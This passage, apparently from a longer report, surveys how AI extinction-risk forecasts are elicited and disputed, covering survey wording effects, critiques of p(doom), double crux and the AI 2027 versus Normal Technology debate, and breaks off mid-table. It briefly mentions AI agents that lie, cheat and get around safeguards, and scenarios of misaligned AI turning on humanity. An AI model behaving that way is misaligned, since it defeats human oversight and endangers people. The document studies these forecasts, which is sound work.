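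Answers about dates depended even more on how the question was asked. The respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the occupations question first had them think about particular jobs, such as surgeon. It also mattered whether the researchers named a year and asked for a probability, or the reverse. For the tasks question, the first method put even odds 34 years away and the second 17. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023.

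*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, found the effect in every prediction question and averaged the two versions, as Grace and colleagues later did. The forecasts are also out of date. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

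Comparisons between studies are harder still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Nobody can say how much of the gap arose because the audience had chosen to come, because more than two years had passed, because the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, or because people picked a range instead of writing a number.

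### Very small numbers

The most extreme result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which put some of the XPT's questions to 912 college graduates online. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The institute then showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

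Two things changed at once, the examples and the format, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest odds that remained. They may have meant only that the event was as unlikely as the list's options allowed, which isn't an estimate. The "1 in X" format can also confuse readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

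Large percentages can be just as hard to interpret. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute hadn't tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. Grace and colleagues doubt that their own respondents' answers would drop nearly as far, because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both groups answered the same question after weeks of thought, and a few sceptics gave figures far below 0.001%, so the percentage format didn't stop them from giving very low probabilities. A shared bias would also push both groups' answers in the same direction. Wording is unlikely to have produced a gap of more than 160-fold when it changed AI researchers'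 answers by at most a factor of two. But the exact ratio deserves little trust, because the sceptics' median lies in the range where the public's answers were unreliable.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't use these figures at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they published in July 2024, begins with the principle that the state may not restrict people because of contested beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. On this principle, officials who limit the open release of AI models, for example, owe the people who lose out an explanation of the probability behind the decision.

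They then argue that nobody can justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI. An insurer can use records of past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. An asteroid researcher can rely on a physical model, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones and using data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to end farming. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgment, and in the XPT a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures barely above zero.

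*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) partly tests the claim about past cases by collecting comparisons that people have used for superhuman AI, such as the impact of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how one combines them, they give starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. So forecasters have cases to reason from, but those cases do little to narrow the starting probability.

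A good track record might be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain her probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it can't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecasters answer different questions. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

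That number is so large mainly because of the set-up. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event below 1%, and luck on the other 99 swamps the difference. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough. If all the questions concern events below 1%, the better forecaster's expected lead on each is about 0.0025, with a variance of about 0.0025, so the number needed is roughly

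$$\frac{1.645^2 \times 0.0025}{0.0025^2} \approx 1{,}100.$$

That study would be large but possible. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) did something similar with AI forecasters, using simulated worlds whose true probabilities the researchers knew. For rare events with an average probability of 1.5%, the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked. This is weak evidence about people, but it shows that exaggeration of small risks can be detected in principle, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Their more general objection still holds. Being good at forecasting elections doesn't make someone an authority on whether aliens will land, and skill at judging lightning deaths might not transfer to AI either.

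Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published figures to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to overestimate. They set aside reasons for underestimation, partly because they think that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a debate about restrictions, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

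The chance that an argument is mistaken is a serious problem for sceptics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) observe in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculation of a tiny risk assumes that her argument is sound, so her overall credence also has to allow for the chance that it isn't. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a risk of 0.001%, she is 99% sure of the argument, and without it she would say 5%. Her overall credence should then be 0.99 × 0.001% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.05%. That is about fifty times the risk her argument gives, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters must allow for this, but they point out that no model can estimate its own chance of being wrong, so the 99% and the 5% are guesses too.

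Their last worry is that a government that puts a made-up probability into a cost-benefit calculation will get a drastic policy out, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether the policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

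*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already answered part of their case. The engineers who warned NASA before it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to cite either. Rough and disputed expert probabilities are normal in risk management, and decision-makers have to work with them when doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good reply to the demand for a model or a long list of past cases, but it doesn't help a minister choose between 0.38% and 3%.

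### Waiting for better evidence

In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR grants a good deal to Narayanan and Kapoor, though she disagrees strongly with them about the risk. She compares science to a court, which throws out rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Scientists also exclude useful evidence, so they reach the truth more slowly than a perfect reasoner would. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a consensus. Cotra still thinks these rules of evidence are worth keeping, because if governments relied less on established science, she would expect vaccine bans sooner than careful AI regulation.

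She objects that these rules, applied to AI, have a serious chance of getting people killed, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, developers dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

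Cotra hopes scientists can reach a consensus quickly enough to support serious technical standards, since researchers can now study AI agents that lie, cheat and get around safeguards, which they could once only speculate about. She says there is "a shot" at this but gives no probability, and she doesn't conclude that governments should act on today's probabilities. Her disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor over method is therefore narrower than it looks. All three want evidence that would persuade people who start from different views, but she thinks waiting for it could be fatal.

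### Asking about the evidence separately

Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance is much the larger part for AI. Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities, but would also ask them how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

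He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The evidence guarantees one star in six, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. It rules out only two sides, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Lohn writes such a state of evidence as three numbers that sum to 1: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then

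$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}.$$

He applies this to the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose medians began at 25% and 0.1%. The values of *C*, *N* and *I* below are hypothetical.

| Group | *C* (Belief) | *N* | *I* | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |
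| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |

With these values, the groups' probabilities differ 250-fold even though they agree exactly on the evidence for catastrophe. They disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn claims only that this is mathematically possible. The concerned group argued from cases where a more intelligent species wiped out another, which suggests a higher *C* than the sceptics', but nobody asked either group for its value.

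This example depends heavily on his formula for probability, which ignores *I* completely. That is odd for someone who is 99.8% ignorant. Another standard conversion splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, and would turn the same rows into about 50% and 25%, a twofold gap. Nobody knows which conversion people make in their heads, if either, so it isn't safe to work backwards from a stated probability to the evidence behind it.

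The same problem arises when a government combines experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, with no evidence against catastrophe, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32. If the remainders are certainty that there won't be a catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 0.042 and another gives 0.03. A minister who hears only "15%" and "20%" can't tell which case applies. Lohn admits that the rules can produce strange results, and that people have had less practice at estimating Belief than probability.

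Plausibility is also easy to misuse. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has no evidence against anything, so she must give every possible disaster a Plausibility of 1. Lohn expects high figures for AI and thinks they may motivate more aggressive policy. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that ignorance would then count in favor of aggressive policy.

A range is simpler. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator might say "between 25% and 50%" instead of 40%. The decision rule still gives an answer unless the range includes the break-even credence. If a law is worthwhile only when the risk is above 1%, someone who says "between 2% and 20%" should support it, but someone who says "between 0.1% and 5%" gets no answer. She has to decide whether to act on the top of the range, act on the middle, or wait.

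### When the dispute is about the number itself

Stipulating a probability works badly with Narayanan and Kapoor because they deny that anyone has grounds for putting the chance of extinction over a few decades at 10%. They write that such a chance would obviously make the issue a top priority, so on that conditional question they are close to people who are far more worried.

No term in the decision rule represents this disagreement. It may come with a low credence, as it does for them, but it doesn't have to. A juror can think the defendant is probably guilty and still vote to acquit, and a legislator can privately put the risk at 5% and still refuse to restrict a company on a hunch. Values affect how much proof someone requires, since a person who hates wrongful restrictions will ask for more. But two people with the same values could require different amounts because they disagree about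 how well governments handle shaky probability estimates. Cotra's remark about vaccine bans is a prediction about how governments behave, not about AI.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes two speakers who argue that a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism, so nobody can assign one to AI doom. Someone with this view who is asked for a probability in a survey may write 0% or 5%, or leave the answer blank, and analysts will then treat the response as a belief about AI. Organisers could avoid this by first asking participants whether they think any number would be meaningful, and what evidence would be enough for a government to act on.

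## Double crux and other ways to find what a dispute turns on

Double crux is a procedure that two opponents can use to ask each other what would change their minds. A survey organiser can't ask this of a respondent who rejects probabilities of AI doom and answers 0%. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) published the original instructions in 2017 and described them as a folk recipe that was still changing.

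### The procedure

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, pick a specific case and, where possible, argue about what to do. CFAR would rather you discussed whether you should have said hello to Steve yesterday than whether you should be more outgoing.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person lists their own before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. They can also search together, by saying aloud what would make them drop a belief.
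4. Check the candidate. Each person imagines the question settled against them and notices whether they would really change their mind.
5. Repeat, often with the crux as the new disagreement, until you reach something you can look up or test.

CFAR's example is a dispute over whether middle-school pupils should wear uniforms. One person thinks they should, because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. The other thinks uniforms don't have this effect. If each would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about the effect, they have a double crux. CFAR counts that as success even before anyone has studied any schools, because the two now agree about what the answer depends on. The method mainly aims to locate the disagreement, which evidence may later narrow.

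The check in step 4 is a thought experiment, and people may misjudge how they would react, as some participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration seem to have done.

Arithmetic is a second way to check a claimed crux. If giving up a crux would make someone abandon a belief entirely, she can't be more confident in the belief than in the crux. Suppose she is 90% sure that a 90-day wait is a mistake, and says her crux is that the wait would give the lead to a less careful country. Then she must be at least 90% sure that the wait would have that effect. If losing the crux would only bring her confidence below 50%, she must still be more than 80% sure of the crux. If she is only 60% sure, she has named a strong consideration but not a crux, and should keep looking for one.

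Two pieces of CFAR's advice cause trouble in disputes about AI. The first is to argue about actions, which is easier than arguing about abstractions. But two people who start from "Congress should enact the wait" might end up with a crux about the danger, the remedy or the remedy's drawbacks, and the procedure has no step for identifying which kind they have. The second is to talk about what one could observe in the world instead of what is good or bad. That is sensible for uniforms, but a person who opposes the wait because she values liberty may feel obliged to offer a factual crux that isn't her real reason.

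### A dispute about AI policy

Richard Ngo and Ben Pace tried double crux in public at an event in Berkeley, where they discussed how valuable it is for people to go into AI policy. Ngo was optimistic and Pace pessimistic. Ngo admits in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* that they "didn't come anywhere near" a double crux during the event. They worked out some cruxes in later discussions, and Pace endorsed the wording as broadly accurate.

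Pace argued that a few small groups have had far more impact than everyone else since the industrial revolution, so people who want to do good should try risky strategies that might have an enormous impact. He also argued that policy is a bad place both for big wins and for learning to think that way. Ngo doubted every step of this argument. For instance, he objected that success isn't the same as impact, because if Facebook hadn't won, MySpace would have.

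Ngo argued that governments are powerful and drove the eradication of smallpox, that they will panic when AI starts causing shocks and turn to whichever advisers are already there, and that several AI companies would probably act on good advice about coordinating, if anyone had any. Ngo and Pace had no crux in common. If Pace had refuted one of these arguments, Ngo would still have had the others, and Pace could have accepted that small groups matter less than he thought while still believing that governments are very hard to influence.

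More usefully, Ngo and Pace found that they disagreed about which step was more likely to fail. Ngo thought that someone would probably find a technical solution to AI safety, but put the chance that it would get the careful oversight it needed at "maybe 50-50". Pace thought that a solution was unlikely, but that people would probably implement it well if they had one. In the table, only Ngo's 50% is his own estimate, and the other numbers are illustrative.

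| | Ngo | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a technical solution | 70% | 30% |
| People use it properly, if found | 50% | 90% |
| Things go well | 35% | 27% |
| Gain if policy guaranteed proper use | 35 points | 3 points |
| The same gain, if he took the other's view on finding a solution | 15 points | 7 points |
| The same gain, if he took the other's view on proper use | 7 points | 15 points |

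One of these two thinks good policy could achieve more than ten times as much as the other thinks it could. But a survey that asked only for the probability of disaster would record answers of 65% and 73%, so they would look like pessimists who nearly agree.

Whether Ngo and Pace have a double crux depends on how large a gain policy must offer to be a better use of people's time than the alternatives. If that bar is 10 points, proper use is a double crux, since taking the other's view on it would move Ngo below the bar and Pace above it. If the bar is 20 points, either question is a crux for Ngo, but neither is one for Pace, who would have to change his mind about both. They could fail to find a shared crux because neither had stated the bar.

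### Many weak reasons

CFAR acknowledges that a person may have something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support the belief, and suggests saying so and moving on. In that case, an opponent has to refute four of them before the belief loses its support.

A sceptic might start from even odds on human extinction from AI and have eight independent reasons for doubt, each of which halves the odds. She would end up at about 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament. Completely refuting one reason would raise her estimate to 0.8%, and refuting three would raise it to 3%, the AI experts' median. She is responsive to argument, but she can truthfully tell an opponent that no single point would make her worried.

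Lewis (2017) argues in *Contra double crux* that most serious disagreements between reasonable people look like this, so a single shared crux is rare. He recommends a method he has seen good philosophers use. Each person offers their strongest considerations, and they rank these by how much each would shift somebody's credence. They then work down the list until reading a book would teach them more than continuing to talk. The value of information, which the 2023 collaboration used to rank its questions, is a numerical version of the same idea. Under this measure, a question that would move someone from 0.4% to 0.8% still counts, and the two people don't need to have the same crux. This was useful in the collaboration because the two camps' best questions differed.

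CFAR's instructors have found in their experience that disputes come down to one consideration surprisingly often, especially when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do. That may well be true of colleagues planning a workshop, but it gives less reason to expect a single crux between people who have spent years collecting arguments about AI.

### Does it work?

The evidence that double crux narrows disagreements is mostly the recollections of people who teach it. One instructor recalled seeing it resolve disagreements completely, though mainly between CFAR staff. At one workshop, instructors taught double crux to half the participants and led the other half in a discussion of how arguments go wrong. By their account, the double crux half did noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But the other half hadn't learned to turn their disputes into concrete predictions,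 so that habit alone might explain the difference. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, a post by a sympathetic member of the same community, observed that the technique had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of double crux. Sabien's *Double Crux*, in the CFAR handbook version, is labeled "Preliminary/tentative" and acknowledges the lack of formal study.

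*Testing the efficacy of disagreement resolution techniques* proposed a good trial of double crux. Researchers would recruit strangers online, ask for their credences on questions with definite answers, and pair those who disagreed most. Some pairs would get no instructions, some would get general advice about being curious and cooperative, and some would take a short course in double crux. After talking for at least half an hour, everyone would give new credences and earn money for accuracy. Lewis suspects that the benefits of double crux come from the good manners it requires, and comparing the pairs given general advice with those taught double crux would test this.

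The plan measured convergence and learning. Convergence was how much closer the pair's credences had become, whether or not they were right. Learning was the change in a person's odds on the correct answer, with each doubling counted as one bit, so going from 20% to 50% is two bits. With 30 people in each group and a plausible spread of scores, the double crux group would have had to beat the advice group by about 0.85 bits to give a statistically significant result. That is roughly the difference between finishing at 50% and finishing at 64%, which is a large effect to expect from a half-hour course. No results seem to have followed. On a question about extinction, a trial like this could measure only convergence, because the correct answer would not be known.

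### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a measured test of structured conversation about AI risk was also uncontrolled. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why superhuman AI would threaten everyone's survival. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question assumed that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so these estimates are conditional and close to the *p* of the decision rule.

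The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. (The one person who had heard nothing isn't shown.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

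The experts' 20% is two people, so their apparent reversal means very little. The general pattern is clearer. It is what one would expect if the arguments themselves persuaded people, since those who had heard them before had less to learn. It also fits the 2023 collaboration, whose sceptics already knew many of the arguments and hardly changed their views.

The event raised the average estimate, but it widened disagreement instead of narrowing it. Beforehand, familiarity with the subject had no significant relation to people's estimates. Afterwards, people less familiar with it gave higher estimates than those who knew it well.

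The study had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote it, although it was testing his own arguments. People who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, although their answers were anonymous. Kestin raised objections, but nobody on stage was there to argue that the risk is small. An equally fluent sceptic might have moved the newcomers 12 points the other way.

### Opponents with data

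Outside AI, adversarial collaboration has done better when the two sides had data that both trusted. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at around $75,000 a year. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising, using a smartphone app that asked people how they felt at random moments. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the app data with Mellers, the arbiter from the 2001 experiments, and published a joint answer in 2023. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. It kept rising for everyone else, and rose faster at high incomes among the happiest. They also agreed on why their earlier results had differed. The questions in the 2010 study were too coarse to distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones, and Killingsworth had looked only at averages.

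That is about the best outcome one can expect, since the disagreement was both located and narrowed. It helped that the decisive data already existed and that neither man had to imagine what he would think if the data came out differently.

A larger project on consciousness went less smoothly. Supporters of two rival theories agreed in advance on what each theory predicted about brain activity, and a neutral team recorded it in 256 people as they looked at images. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp gave up its theory. When a theory fails a test, its supporters can usually blame some assumption that connects the theory to the test, and both AI camps could do the same. Blake, one of the 2023 sceptics, already doubted how evaluators test models, so he could blame their methods for a result that went against him.

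### Reading the cruxes off the transcript

When people who disagree never meet, researchers can look for the source of the disagreement in their public statements. *Why They Disagree* did this with 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many prominent people on both sides. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects and broke the arguments into premises, and a third model reconciled their versions. Each premise was labelled as a definition, fact, forecast, causal claim or value judgment. The models also filled in premises that a speaker seemed to rely on without stating.

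Next, the models compared pairs of arguments, one from an optimist and one from a pessimist. Of the 9,182 pairs about existential risk, 82% had incompatible conclusions. In those pairs, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other and marked a contradiction as a root if resolving another one wouldn't make it disappear.

| Type of premise | Share of premises used | Share of root disagreements |
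|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining contradictions were about definitions. Speakers mostly disagreed about what AI will do and why, and less about present facts or values than one would expect from how often they mentioned them. In the debate over AI companions, value judgments were more prominent, at about a third of the contradictions, because people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be real. That part of the data was small, and the share of value contradictions wasn't significantly higher than expected.

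The dispute between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, shows what the method can and can't find. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models traced their dispute to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about risks that allow no second chance.

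This map is helpful, but the contradictions it shows aren't necessarily cruxes. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to keeping very complex software free of bugs for a hundred years, so gradual progress might delay his worry without removing it. LeCun has three separate arguments for his conclusion, so refuting one leaves the other two. The models identified which premises clash, but not whether either man would change his conclusion if he gave one up.

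The human checks were also limited. Two doctoral students fully accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked them only against the models' own summaries. The test also reused 30 summaries on which an earlier version had done worse, so it wasn't entirely fresh. The students didn't check the later stage, in which the models classified each pair's disagreement. Filling in unstated premises is hardest for values, since speakers left 42.5% of their value judgments implicit.

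More importantly, the finding that morals matter little comes from speakers who were mostly arguing about how large the danger is, which is *p* in the decision rule. An argument over whether the risk is real may never get as far as what people should give up to reduce it. One pair from the study's jobs debate suggests what happens when an argument does get that far. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, and half of their root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent government action. They may be unusual, since value judgments were only 6.7% of the roots across the whole jobs debate. But that share may be low because few podcast guests are asked to choose a policy.

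### Asking a model for the cruxes in advance

Asking a language model to predict which questions a dispute will depend on, before anyone starts arguing, would take much less effort. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with language models instead of people as the forecasters, so the results show only whether a model can predict where a set of model forecasts will disagree.

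A model wrote nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games, using the same scouting reports for all nine. Another model wrote about 30 forecasts, after searching the web, for each of 15 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. The researchers then had a model compare the forecasts in pairs and list the factual questions on which they differed. Separately, they asked a model that hadn't seen the forecasts to predict what those questions would be. They grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained entries from both lists.

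In the basketball games, 13.4% of the groups did, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so that the two lists became mixtures of each other. On the Metaculus questions, 39.9% did, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. A score below the shuffled one means that the predicted questions and the real ones were about noticeably different things, not that the model did worse than guessing. In a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, while one real disagreement was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

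That example also shows a weakness in the test. The number of turnovers a team forced is a recorded fact, so when two forecasts differ on it, one may simply contain a misreading. The study counted every crux equally, however much it would have changed the forecast. The models were small and cheap, and another model judged which questions matched. On Metaculus, the predicting model saw only the question, not the news that the forecasts relied on. Asking for more specific predictions closed about a third of the gap in the basketball games. Reber and colleagues also mention CruxBench, a benchmark that asks models to name a crux and scores them by how far the answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for choosing the moment at random.

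Having a model read one finished forecast worked better than asking in advance. It slightly exceeded the shuffled score on Metaculus. In the basketball games it came close to that score but still missed many of the disagreements found by comparing all nine forecasts.

Nobody has shown that people are as bad as these models at predicting the sources of their disagreements. If they are, the lists of cruxes that CFAR asks people to write before talking will omit much of what matters, and the 2023 collaboration's questions probably did too. Comparing finished arguments might find more, and the written explanations from the 2022 tournament would be good material for testing this.

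## A joint statement by authors with opposing forecasts

Two groups published opposing accounts of AI's future in April 2025. Later that year they compared their arguments, and some members published a list of what they agreed on. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that within a decade superhuman AI would change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did. In its scenario, AI companies automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. In Alexander's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, machines run most of the economy by about 2029, and misaligned AI could turn on humanity as early as 2030. The *AI 2027* group thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later.

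The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* twelve days later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, also think that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations slowly rearrange their work around the products. Each stage limits how fast AI can change the world, so they expect the economic and social transformation to take decades. They call "AI is normal technology" a description of today's AI, a prediction and a prescription. They are candid about combining the three, but a reader who accepts the prediction may feel obliged to accept the prescription too, even though it doesn't follow from the prediction.

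### The causal claims in dispute

The two sides disagree about who has to adopt AI before it has large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as scoring criminal risk, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, largely for safety reasons. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects that these are the most cautious users, and that the boldest ones set the pace. Its forecast depends most on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation and already use their newest models. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to remove other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

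They also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important applications to develop slowly, as self-driving cars did. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay shows only how inefficiently current AI learns from data. This reply is good for driving but weaker for drug trials, where even a very quick learner has to wait to see what happens to the patients.

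The AI Futures Project expects rapid change mainly because of recursive self-improvement, which barely appears in the original Normal Technology essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the systems, so better technical design can't remove them. In CFAR's terms, self-improvement is a crux for one side only. However, Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

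Some of the dispute is about how people use AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two surveys probably asked different things, and a better one could settle the matter without any forecasting. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor observe that both camps seem to be growing more certain as more evidence comes in.

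### Looking for a near-term disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automating AI research. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who belonged to neither team. They spent two days looking for near-term points on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

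Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When AI Builds AI*, which appears to describe the same workshop. Each side has assumptions that let it treat contrary evidence as temporary. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress see clumsy software that engineers will soon fix. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress think the rest will follow, while those who expect slow progress reply that the easy tasks were automated first.

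A rule from computer science called Amdahl's law, which the workshop used, shows how two people can agree for years and then disagree enormously. Suppose that AI takes over a share *f* of the work of research and does it *s* times as fast as people. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If AI does half the work 100 times as fast, research goes only about twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. If AI does nine-tenths of the work at that speed, research goes about 9 times as fast. Someone who thinks the last tenth will always need humans expects research to go at most 10 times as fast, however fast the AI becomes, while someone who thinks AI will soon take over that tenth expects no such limit. The two can make identical forecasts until AI is doing most of the work.

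This may not be true of forecasters in general. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The workshop may have failed as much because it had few participants, who knew the same evidence well, as because of the structure of the dispute.

### Eleven points of agreement

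Carlini then drafted a joint essay from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Asterisk* magazine on 12 November. Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with two others, took part.

The essay depends on a definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. The table sorts the essay's eleven points by kind and keeps their original numbering.

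| Kind | What both sides accept |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 (3). It may still fail at mundane tasks, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 (4). AI will matter at least as much as the internet (5). |
| Conditional claims | Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology (1). If companies develop and deploy strong AGI in the near future, it won't be (2). If AI improved very rapidly in secret, that would be dangerous (11). |
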